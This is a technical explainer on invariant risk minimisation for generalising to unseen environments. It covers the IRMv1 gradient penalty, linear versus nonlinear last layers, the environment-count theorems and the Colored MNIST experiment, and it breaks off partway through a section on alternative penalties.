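# Nonlinear invariant risk minimisation: penalties, optimisation and guarantees on unseen environments

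## Invariant risk minimisation and its linear last layer

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several sources, with the aim that they also work on sources not seen in training. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to address a common failure. If most photographs of cows in a training set show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, a neural network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal. It will then misclassify a cow on a beach.

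The remedy requires knowing where the data came from. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and perhaps 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass differs between the countries, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Common practice is to shuffle all the examples together before training, which destroys this information. IRM keeps the sources separate and tries to learn features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

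Invariant risk minimisation allows predictors of any form, but the practical version uses only linear functions of the features to check whether the relation between features and target stays the same across environments. Some researchers think this linear check is enough, while others want to check nonlinear functions too. Others would first recover the causal variables behind the data, and sceptics doubt that any of these approaches beats ordinary training on nonlinear problems.

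### Environments, risk and the two halves of a predictor

An environment $e$ is one data source or condition, with its own joint distribution of input $X^e$ and label $Y^e$. The learner has data from a few training environments, $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$, and cares about a much larger set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ that contains them. The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right].$$

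The worst-case risk, which the literature also calls out-of-distribution risk, is the largest of these over all environments, seen and unseen:

$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f).$$

In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) considers averaging over environments instead of taking the maximum, but objects that people rarely know enough to specify how probable each environment is. He also concedes that a few very noisy environments can dominate the maximum and hide differences between predictors in the others.

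Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the training data and minimises the average loss. IRM differs in treating the predictor as two functions in sequence. The representation $\Phi$, usually a neural network, turns an input into features, and the last layer $w$ turns features into a prediction, so that $f = w \circ \Phi$. (The IRM literature calls $w$ the classifier, even in regression problems.)

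### A three-variable example

Arjovsky and colleagues motivate the method with a toy problem small enough to solve by hand. Three assignments, run in order, generate the data:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

So $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from the other two. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The full set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ allows any replacement of the rules for $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as setting $X_2$ to a million, and any noise variance for $Y$ up to some finite maximum.

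A least-squares regression can use either input or both. The best coefficients, and the mean squared errors that go with them, are as follows.

| Inputs | Best coefficients | At $\sigma^2 = 10$ | At $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | $1/(\sigma^2+1)$, $\;\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.048, 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

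Only the regression on $X_1$ keeps the same coefficient across environments, but it has by far the largest training error of the three, 11 times that of the full regression in one environment and 21 times in the other. Ordinary training therefore relies mostly on $X_2$, giving it a weight of 15/16 on the pooled data and $X_1$ a weight of 1/16. In the environment where $X_2$ is set to a million, that predictor is off by more than 900,000.

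The predictor $\hat Y = X_1$ is unaffected by the change. Its worst-case risk is the largest noise variance that $Y$ can have. Any linear predictor with nonzero weight on $X_2$ has unbounded worst-case risk, since $X_2$ can be arbitrarily large. $\hat Y = X_1$ also describes how $Y$ is generated, which is why this literature discusses invariance and causation together.

In the thesis, Arjovsky keeps the noise fixed and changes the third rule to $X_2 \leftarrow \beta Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$, with $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$ in the training environments. The relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ can now change sign, so relying on $X_2$, the most useful feature in training, leads to very large errors in a test environment with $\beta = -200$. The solution is again to use $X_1$ alone.

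Several older methods fail on the 2019 version. Robust optimisation minimises the largest risk among the training environments, but Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, its solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of those risks, and every weighting of these two environments favours $X_2$. Many domain adaptation methods look for features with the same distribution in every environment, which excludes $X_1$ because its spread grows with $\sigma^2$. Invariant causal prediction, published by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen in 2016, inspired IRM. It searches for a subset of the inputs whose regression errors have the same distribution in every environment. The correct regression fails this test because its errors have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The search also runs over all subsets of the inputs, which is unworkable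 for images because the number of subsets is exponential in the number of pixels and no fixed set of pixels contains the cow in every photograph.

### The constrained problem

What singles out $X_1$ is that one regression on it is the best regression in both environments. Arjovsky and colleagues turn this into a definition. A representation $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor if there is a single last layer $w$ that minimises the risk on top of $\Phi$ in every environment at once. IRM then looks for the most accurate predictor of that kind:

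$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{u} R^e(u \circ \Phi) \;\text{ in every training environment } e.$$

Here $u$ ranges over all possible last layers, so the constraint requires that none has lower risk than $w$ in any training environment. Both the sum and the constraint are necessary. In the example, the regression on $X_1$ satisfies the constraint, but so does the constant predictor, which uses no inputs and always predicts zero. The summed risk is 30 for $X_1$ and 60 for the constant, so minimising the sum favours $X_1$. The pooled regression on both inputs has a lower summed risk, about 1.9, but it violates the constraint.

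The problem is bi-level because each constraint is itself a minimisation. Checking whether a pair $(\Phi, w)$ is admissible requires finding the best last layer on $\Phi$ in each environment, and every small change to $\Phi$ changes all of those inner solutions. Seven years after co-writing the original paper, Lopez-Paz (2026) returns to the problem and the example in *Against All Likelihood* and still describes the optimisation as non-convex and computationally hard.

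If $w$ may be any function whatever, the constraint has a simple statistical meaning. Write

$$m_e(z) = \mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = z]$$

for the average label in environment $e$ among inputs with features $z$. The value of an unrestricted $w$ at one $z$ puts no limit on its value at another, so one can minimise the risk separately at each $z$. For squared loss the best single guess is the mean, which makes $w(z) = m_e(z)$ the optimal last layer in environment $e$. One $w$ can be optimal in two environments only if their means agree at every $z$ that occurs in both. Conversely, if the means do agree there, then setting $w(z)$ to the common value gives a last layer that is optimal in both.

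For logistic loss with labels $-1$ and $+1$, the best guess at $z$ is the log-odds,

$$w(z) = \log \frac{1 + m_e(z)}{1 - m_e(z)},$$

which rises strictly with $m_e(z)$. Equal guesses again mean equal averages, and the same argument goes through. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, write out the proof for both losses. They also deal with an awkward case: when the features determine the label completely, the log-odds are infinite and no optimal $w$ exists, so they require only that some $w$ come within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in every environment, for each $\varepsilon > 0$.

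So full invariance, meaning optimality among all functions, is equivalent to $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)]$ being the same in all environments, but only where their features overlap. For a binary label, the mean determines the whole distribution, so given overlap the condition becomes the one Lopez-Paz states, that the label is independent of the environment given the features. For a real-valued label, the condition is weaker than conditional independence. In the three-variable example, $X_1$ satisfies it even though the variance of $Y$ given $X_1$ doubles from one environment to the other.

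### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

Nobody can search over all functions $w$ for every candidate $\Phi$. To get something trainable, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the hard constraint by an invariance penalty $\mathbb{D}$, which measures how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e).$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the price of a violation. What remains is to choose $\mathbb{D}$, and here they restrict $w$ to linear functions, starting with squared loss. The best linear last layer in environment $e$ then has a closed form, provided the matrix is invertible:

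$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e) Y^e].$$

The obvious penalty is the squared distance $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$. It behaves badly, and the toy problem is enough to see why. Take the representation $\Phi(x) = (x_1, c\,x_2)$, where $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ gets in, and take $w = (1, 0)$, so that the prediction is $X_1$ throughout. For any $c \neq 0$ the distance penalty works out to

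$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\right)^2 \left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

At $c = 0$, $X_2$ is removed, $w$ is optimal and the penalty is zero. Near $c = 0$ the penalty is enormous, because least squares compensates for a tiny feature with a huge coefficient. Gradient descent from any nonzero $c$ therefore moves away from the invariant solution. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the penalty also approaches zero as $c$ grows. By the formula, it instead levels off at $(\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1))^2$, about 0.83 when $\sigma^2 = 10$, because the coefficient on $X_1$ is still wrong. Their objection still holds, because the penalty decreases as nonzero $c$ moves away from zero.

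The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, and one can avoid it by multiplying through. A least-squares solution is one that satisfies the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, so a penalty can measure the violation of those equations directly:

$$\mathbb{D}_{lin}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e] \right\|^2.$$

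This is zero exactly when $w$ is the best linear last layer. In the toy problem it equals $c^2\sigma^4$, which is smooth in $c$ and has its minimum at the correct value, $c = 0$.

An optimiser can still drive the penalty $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ to nearly zero without making the predictor any more invariant. Multiplying the features $\Phi$ by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing the last layer $w$ by $\gamma$ leaves the predictor and its risk unchanged but multiplies the penalty by $\gamma^2$. This is possible because the split between $\Phi$ and $w$ is arbitrary, so any invertible transformation can be moved out of $w$ and into $\Phi$. For the same reason, one can fix $w$ in advance and train only $\Phi$, which prevents this rescaling.

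The fixed last layer can be as simple as the number 1, with $\Phi$ producing a single output that serves as the prediction. This looks as if it should lose something. For linear predictors $v^\top x$ and convex, differentiable risks, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it doesn't. They show that one can write $v$ as a linear representation followed by a linear last layer that is optimal in every environment if and only if

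$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for all } e.$$

If $v = \Phi^\top w$ and $w$ is optimal on $\Phi$, the risk has zero gradient with respect to $w$, so $\Phi\nabla R^e(v) = 0$. Multiplying by $w^\top$ gives the condition $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$. Conversely, $v^\top \nabla R^e(v)$ is the rate at which the risk changes as $v$ is scaled up. If that rate is zero then, by convexity, no rescaling of $v$ lowers the risk, and $v^\top$ serves as the representation with $w = 1$ on top. Kamath and colleagues extend this result to unrestricted representations by showing that, under squared or logistic loss, linear last layers of any dimension admit the same predictors as a single scalar.

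For the toy problem one can solve the condition completely. With $v = (v_1, v_2)$ it reads

$$\sigma^2\left(v_1^2 + 2v_1v_2 + 2v_2^2 - v_1 - 2v_2\right) + v_2^2 = 0.$$

This has to hold at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, so the bracket and $v_2^2$ must each be zero. That leaves $v = (1, 0)$, which is the right answer, and $v = (0, 0)$, which is trivial. Two environments and a linear check are enough here, and theorems extend this to a wider class of linear problems. However, the two admissible points are isolated from each other, so the problem isn't convex even in this tiny case, and where training ends can depend on where it starts.

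What remains is to get beyond squared loss. With one output and $w = 1$, the quantity inside $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ is $\mathbb{E}[(\Phi(X^e) - Y^e)\,\Phi(X^e)]$. That is the derivative of the risk (with the squared loss halved) when one multiplies the output by $w$ and evaluates at $w = 1$. A derivative makes sense for other losses too, which gives the practical method, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2.$$

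At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the hard constraint for linear $w$. If the network has several outputs, the same scalar multiplies all of them. The squared gradient from a single small batch overestimates the true value on average, because squaring turns sampling noise into a positive bias. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore multiply the gradients from two independent batches instead. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies the same bi-level problem and gradient penalty to text classification.

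### Larger classes of last layer

IRMv1 checks one thing per environment, namely whether scaling the prediction up or down would lower the risk. The original definition compares $w$ with every function. Between these extremes lies a range of conditions, for which Arjovsky's thesis supplies the vocabulary. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be a class of functions from features to predictions. A representation $\Phi$ with a last layer $w \in \mathcal{W}$ is $\mathcal{W}$-invariant if

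$$R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{u \in \mathcal{W}} R^e(u \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every environment } e,$$

and a penalty enforces $\mathcal{W}$-invariance if it can be zero only when this holds. Linear invariance is the case where $\mathcal{W}$ contains only the linear functions, and full invariance the case where it contains all functions. Every fully invariant predictor is also linearly invariant, as Kamath and colleagues note, because multiplying by a constant is one of the changes that full invariance already covers.

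How much the choice of $\mathcal{W}$ matters is easiest to see by nudging the last layer. Add a small multiple of some function $h \in \mathcal{W}$ to $w$. Under squared loss, and for a class closed under addition and scaling, $w$ is optimal in environment $e$ exactly when no such nudge changes the risk to first order:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w(\Phi(X^e)) - Y^e)\, h(\Phi(X^e))\right] = 0 \quad \text{for all } h \in \mathcal{W}.$$

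The function $h$ is a test function, used to check whether the prediction error still correlates with something in the features. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) rewrites IRM in this form, with the prediction itself as the only feature. Full invariance then means that the error is uncorrelated with every function of the prediction. IRMv1 uses only one test function, the identity.

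A single test function can fail to detect that a predictor is not invariant. Suppose a predictor outputs 1 or 2, equally often, in each of two environments. In environment A the average label is 1.2 when the output is 1 and 1.9 when the output is 2. In environment B the averages are 0.8 and 2.1. The errors in A (output minus average label), weighted by the output, are $-0.2 \times 1$ and $0.1 \times 2$, which cancel. In B the signs are reversed and the errors cancel too, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero. Adding the constant test function $h = 1$, which amounts to giving the last layer an intercept, would detect the problem here, since the average error is $-0.05$ in A and $+0.05$ in B. But an output with $k$ possible values needs $k$ independent test functions to rule out every such cancellation, and a neural network's output can take a continuum of values.

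Arjovsky and colleagues knew that the linear check can wrongly pass a representation. Their example is the representation that maps every input to zero. Every linear last layer on it predicts zero, so all are equally good and the penalty is zero, even if the average label is far from zero. They answer that the risk term in the objective would rule out such a predictor, and that in general minimising the risk pushes $\Phi$ towards a point where the fixed last layer is optimal among all functions. They don't prove this, and the two-valued predictor above is a reason for caution. Its average labels, pooled over A and B, are exactly 1 and 2, so adjusting its outputs would not lower the risk in ordinary training on the pooled data.

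They therefore left open whether some non-invariant predictors escape both the risk term and the penalty. (Kamath and colleagues later found one in a problem with two binary inputs.) They also left open the benefits of enforcing invariance over larger classes $\mathcal{W}$, but hoped that a larger class would discard more non-invariant predictors with fewer training environments. This would be valuable because the number of environments in their linear theorem can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and they couldn't find a nonlinear counterpart of its main assumption. Their experiment with coloured digits also hinted that a larger class might help, since a linear last layer could not always express the relation between a trained network's output and the label.

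It remained unclear how to build a penalty for nonlinear last layers, and in 2019 Arjovsky called the search for algorithms that enforce nonlinear invariance "a completely open research problem". A zero gradient guarantees that $w$ is optimal only if the risk is convex in the variables being differentiated. This holds for the coefficients of a linear last layer under squared or logistic loss. It generally fails for the weights of a neural network, where, as Arjovsky points out in the thesis, a zero gradient may only indicate a meaningless saddle point. Both losses are still convex in the prediction, and Huh and Baidya rely on this when they treat the first-order condition over all test functions as sufficient for optimality. But that condition covers infinitely many functions, and a training procedure can check only finitely many of them.

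## The view that a linear last layer is enough

Training may not need to compare the last layer $w$ with every possible alternative. IRM doesn't restrict the representation $\Phi$, and a flexible enough $\Phi$ can do whatever a nonlinear last layer would have done. If so, a last layer that multiplies by 1 is as general as any other, and a nonlinear penalty is unnecessary.

### What the representation can absorb

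Suppose some nonlinear last layer $u$ is optimal on $\Phi$ in every environment. Since $u \circ \Phi$ is itself a function of the input, a network could learn it as its representation and leave the last layer at 1. This predictor passes the linear check, as every fully invariant predictor does. IRMv1 can therefore represent every fully invariant predictor as $1 \cdot \Phi$.

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example that needs a nonlinear $\Phi$. Let $Y = X^2$, where $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that depends on the environment. $X$ is the only cause of $Y$, yet the only invariant rule that is linear in $X$ always predicts zero. A network that can compute $\Phi(x) = x^2$ solves the problem exactly with $w = 1$.

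The linear check also passes some useless representations, so the view depends on the loss to rule them out. One is the map that sends every input to zero. A less obvious one, in the three-variable example, is the single feature $2X_1 - X_2$. It is uncorrelated with $Y$ at both noise levels, so its best linear coefficient is zero in both training environments and the penalty vanishes. But the resulting predictor always outputs zero, and $X_1$ achieves a better objective value because its risk is lower.

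The view also relies on the unproved claim of Arjovsky and colleagues that the loss will make the fixed last layer optimal among all functions. The claim is plausible because, if some function $u$ improved the predictions, training could lower the risk by replacing $\Phi$ with $u \circ \Phi$. However, the replacement might raise the penalty unless $u$ is optimal in every environment. The argument therefore works for representations that are already fully invariant, but it doesn't settle whether the claim holds for others.

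Checking that a linear last layer is optimal also takes little compute. The risk is convex in the layer's coefficients, so a zero gradient is enough to show that they are optimal, and training never has to solve an inner optimisation problem.

Another argument for simplicity concerns environments whose features don't overlap. Suppose the features lie between 0 and 1 in environment A and between 2 and 3 in environment B. No value occurs in both, so full invariance imposes no constraint, because a function that follows A's average labels on the first interval and B's on the second is optimal in both environments. A linear $w$ has to fit both intervals with one line. If it succeeds, the same line gives predictions at 1.5 or 10. In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that a simple relation satisfied in each environment separately may hold in unobserved regions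 too. They add that linearity is only the simplest structure that might allow this.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that $\Phi$ can absorb any nonlinearity. A network that flexible could output A's averages on A's inputs and B's averages on B's inputs, and a last layer of 1 would then pass the check. Requiring $w$ to be linear would restrict nothing, so any ability to extrapolate would have to come from limits on $\Phi$. In his thesis, Arjovsky likewise expects learning powerful invariances to require both expressive networks and good built-in preferences among functions. He thinks the preferences that help on unfamiliar environments will probably differ from those that help on familiar data.

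### One number as the last layer

For predictors that are linear in the input, a scalar last layer is enough, because a coefficient vector $v \in \mathbb{R}^d$ is invariant exactly when $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every environment $e$ (Theorem 4 of Arjovsky and colleagues). The theorem also shows that the matrices $\Phi$ for which $v = \Phi^\top w$, with $w$ optimal in all environments, are those whose nullspace (the set of input directions that $\Phi$ maps to zero) is orthogonal to $v$ and contains all the gradients $\nabla R^e(v)$.

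With $\Phi$ fixed, varying $w$ reaches exactly the vectors orthogonal to the nullspace of $\Phi$. By convexity, $v$ has the lowest risk of these vectors in environment $e$ when the gradient of the risk at $v$ is orthogonal to all of them, and so lies in the nullspace.

In the three-variable example with $v = (1, 0)$, the gradients (with the squared loss halved) are $(0, -10)$ and $(0, -20)$. Both point along $X_2$, so $\Phi$ must discard $X_2$ and has rank 1. In general, $\Phi$ can have rank up to $d$ minus the number of linearly independent gradients. IRMv1 searches only for a representation with a single output, but Arjovsky and colleagues argue that generalisation to unseen environments depends on whether the resulting predictor also has a high-rank decomposition.

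Under squared loss, the condition gives one quadratic equation in $v$ for each environment. The solutions form an ellipsoid through the origin and that environment's own least-squares solution. An invariant predictor must lie on all the ellipsoids. Each further environment typically lowers the dimension of their intersection by one, which suggests that enough environments would leave only the correct predictor.

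### How many environments a linear theorem needs

Passing the check on the training environments is useful only if the predictor remains invariant elsewhere. Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues gives conditions under which it does. The model is a linear regression with hidden variables:

$$Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \epsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e).$$

The label depends on $Z_1$ through fixed coefficients $\gamma$, and the noise $\epsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The other variables, $Z_2$, may correlate with $Z_1$ and the noise in any way, which is how spurious features enter. The learner sees only $X$, a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ from which some matrix $\tilde S$ can recover $Z_1$. The model does not assume Gaussian data, a causal graph or a particular kind of intervention, whereas invariant causal prediction relied on all three for its guarantee.

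The theorem also needs the environments to differ enough. They lie in *linear general position* of degree $r$ if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ of them and, for every nonzero $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$,

$$\dim \operatorname{span}\left\{ \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \epsilon^e] \right\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} > d - r.$$

Under these assumptions, if the same linear last layer is optimal for a representation of rank $r$ in every training environment, that layer is optimal in all environments.

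To see why, let $x = \Phi^\top w - \tilde S^\top \gamma$ be the difference between the learned coefficients and the true ones. Substituting the model into the normal equations shows that every vector in the displayed set lies in the nullspace of $\Phi$, which has dimension $d - r$. If $x$ were not zero, general position would make these vectors span more than $d - r$ dimensions, which is impossible. So $x = 0$, and the learned predictor is the true one.

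The number of environments required, $m$, comes from counting the conditions that must hold for some $x$ to make the vectors span only $d - r$ dimensions. The vectors form the rows of an $m \times d$ matrix. For this matrix to have rank $d - r$, it must satisfy $r(m - d + r)$ independent conditions, but $x$ has only $d$ free parameters. The conditions outnumber the parameters when $r(m - d + r) > d$, or equivalently when $m > d - r + d/r$. Arjovsky and colleagues use this argument to prove that, with this many environments, general position fails only for a set of covariance matrices of measure zero. With nine inputs, a representation needs at least 18 environments if it has rank 1, 10 if it has rank 3, and two if it has rank 9.

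General position can fail in practice even though the exceptions have measure zero, because real environments don't draw their covariances at random. In the three-variable example, only $\sigma^2$ changes in training. At $x = (-1, 0)$ the vectors are all multiples of $(1, 2)$, so general position of degree 1 fails however many values of $\sigma^2$ one adds. This $x$ corresponds to the useless feature $2X_1 - X_2$, which the theorem would have excluded had general position held. IRM still succeeds there with two environments, because minimising the loss rules out that feature.

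IRM can also work with fewer environments than the theorem requires on larger problems. Arjovsky and colleagues extended the example to ten causes and ten effects of the label, with 1,000 samples from each of three environments. They tested eight versions of the problem, some with a hidden confounder and some with the inputs mixed together. The theorem requires at least 13 environments for a representation of rank 10. With three, IRM estimated the coefficients more accurately than ordinary training in all eight versions, and in most of them by orders of magnitude. Arjovsky's thesis states an extension of the theorem to nonlinear predictors, but the linear case is the only one in which he easily establishes that almost all sets of environments satisfy the assumption.

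### The threshold for spurious features

Theorem 9 gives a sufficient number of environments and leaves open what happens with fewer. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found an exact threshold for a classification problem. A label $y$ is $+1$ with a fixed probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. It generates $d_c$ invariant features and $d_e$ spurious ones (which they call environmental):

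$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e, \sigma_e^2 I).$$

Only the mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the spurious features change with the environment. The input is an injective linear mixture of $z_c$ and $z_e$, each environment provides unlimited data, and $\Phi$ is linear. The target is the *optimal invariant predictor*, which uses all of $z_c$ and none of $z_e$. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the means and variances, this predictor is the global minimum of the IRM objective if and only if there are more than $d_e$ training environments.

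The failure below the threshold comes from a projection that makes spurious features look invariant. Take a unit vector $p$ and use the single number $p^\top z_e$ as a feature. Given the label, it is Gaussian with mean $y\,p^\top\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, so its optimal coefficient in logistic regression is

$$\frac{2\,p^\top \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}.$$

This coefficient normally changes with the environment. But if some $p$ satisfies $p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2 \tilde\mu$ in every training environment, for a fixed number $\tilde\mu$, then the coefficient is $2\tilde\mu$ in all of them. This condition gives one linear equation per training environment, with one unknown per spurious dimension, so a solution exists when the means are linearly independent, which requires at most $d_e$ training environments.

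Suppose, for example, that there are two spurious features and two training environments, with means $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and variances 1 and 2. Projecting onto $p = (1, 2)/\sqrt5$ gives means of $1/\sqrt5$ and $2/\sqrt5$, in proportion to the variances, so the optimal coefficient is about 0.89 in both environments. In a new environment with mean $(-1, -1)$ and variance 1, the optimal coefficient would be about $-2.68$, so the learned coefficient has the wrong sign. A third training environment would add a third equation for the two unknowns, and in general no $p$ would satisfy all three.

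With too few environments, a predictor that adds such a feature does better on the IRM objective than the optimal invariant predictor. Adding $p^\top z_e$ to $z_c$ gives the predictor more information about the label, so its training risk is strictly lower. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor using only spurious features can make fewer training errors than the optimal invariant one if the projected feature separates the classes more sharply than the invariant features do.

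This result is only weak evidence against linear last layers in particular. The log-odds of the label are linear in $z_c$ and $p^\top z_e$, with the same coefficients in every training environment. The label probability given these features is therefore identical across the training environments, so the representation satisfies full invariance there. A penalty with nonlinear test functions would not rule it out either, because the failure below the threshold comes from having too few environments.

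Above the threshold, the linear view has a better guarantee than Theorem 9 offered. With 3 invariant and 6 spurious dimensions and no others, Theorem 9 requires 10 environments for a representation of rank 3, while the new guarantee requires 7. The gap widens when the input has many more dimensions than the hidden features, as images do, because the number Theorem 9 requires grows with the input dimension. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that Theorem 9 doesn't connect the rank of $\Phi$ to IRM's objective, so it motivates the objective without guaranteeing anything about its solution.

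They tested the threshold in a simulation with those 3 and 6 dimensions. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% until they reversed the signs of the spurious features' means at test time. With fewer than six environments, IRM did about as badly as ordinary training under the reversal. With seven or more, it did much better and came close to the optimal invariant predictor. With exactly six, it still occasionally found the invariant solution, perhaps because the competing solution is then a single point that the optimiser can easily miss. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ordinary solution unless they tuned $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully.

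In slides for ICLR 2021, Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote that having more environments than spurious dimensions "seems unachievable in practice". They thought the number of environments needed probably had to grow linearly with the number of spurious dimensions without stronger assumptions.

Within their own data model, a different linear method needs far fewer environments. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, drop the IRM objective and locate the spurious directions from simple statistics. Their first algorithm computes the average input of the positive class in each environment. The invariant features contribute the same amount to every average, so differences between the averages lie only in spurious directions. It takes $d_e + 1$ environments to reveal all of these directions, the same number as for IRM. The second algorithm compares covariance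 matrices instead. If $B$ is the matrix that maps spurious features into the input, the positive-class covariances of two environments differ by

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top.$$

This one difference reveals every spurious direction, so two environments are enough as long as their variances differ. Both algorithms remove these directions and then fit an ordinary linear classifier, which is a convex problem and so has no bad local minima.

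The threshold therefore applies to the IRM objective, and data from only two environments can contain enough information. But the second algorithm depends heavily on the covariance structure of the model, and with finite data it becomes unreliable when the two variances are close. For real images and text, Wang and colleagues apply their methods to features from already trained networks and report consistent gains in worst-group accuracy. This again puts a linear last layer on a nonlinear representation, but the network learns the representation before the search for invariance begins.

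### The coloured digits

None of these theorems covers a neural network trained with IRMv1. The original evidence for that case is an experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues on Colored MNIST, a modified version of a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They constructed it in three steps:

- Digits 0 to 4 get a preliminary label of 0, and digits 5 to 9 a label of 1.
- With probability 25% the label flips, so even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time.
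- The image becomes red for label 1 and green for label 0, except that the colour flips with probability 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

A classifier that looks only at colour averages 85% accuracy in training and gets 10% in the test environment. The digit's shape is a weaker but stable clue. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the two training environments and averaged the results over ten runs.

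| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |

IRMv1 lost about 17 points of training accuracy but gained about 50 points in the test environment, where it came within about 6 points of a network given no colour information. This is good evidence that a linear check can remove a spurious feature from a nonlinear problem, but the problem is favourable because colour amounts to a single spurious dimension and there are two environments to expose it. Arjovsky and colleagues also note that methods that match the distribution of features within each class could in principle do equally well here, because the digits and the label proportions are the same in every environment.

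Arjovsky and colleagues then checked whether the trained networks were invariant. Each network has a single output $h$, so they could plot the probability of label 1 at each value of $h$, separately for each environment. The curves for IRMv1 agreed more closely across environments than those for ordinary training, but they diverged at extreme values of $h$. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute this divergence to the small number of examples there. The curves also led them to remark that a linear last layer cannot always express the relation between $h$ and the label probability.

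That remark weakens the argument that $\Phi$ absorbs all the nonlinearity. Under logistic loss, the last layer $w = 1$ is optimal among all functions of $h$ only if the label probability given $h$ equals $1/(1 + e^{-h})$. If that probability follows a curve of another shape, some nonlinear function of $h$ would predict better. Flexible networks can represent an output for which $w = 1$ is optimal, but training did not always find one.

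### A penalty measured in units of risk

Some failures of IRMv1 come from how it measures a violation, and one can try to repair these while keeping the last layer linear. In 2021 Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, traced one such failure to the Gram matrix of the features,

$$G_e = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top].$$

For squared loss, the penalty measures the violation of the normal equations, $\|G_e(w - w^e_\Phi)\|^2$, where $w^e_\Phi$ is the best linear last layer in environment $e$. If $G_e$ has a very small eigenvalue, $w$ can be far from $w^e_\Phi$ along the corresponding eigenvector while barely increasing the penalty.

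Their alternative uses the square root of the matrix. Under squared loss it has an exact meaning:

$$R^e(w^\top\Phi) = R^e\big((w^e_\Phi)^\top\Phi\big) + \left\|G_e^{1/2}(w - w^e_\Phi)\right\|^2.$$

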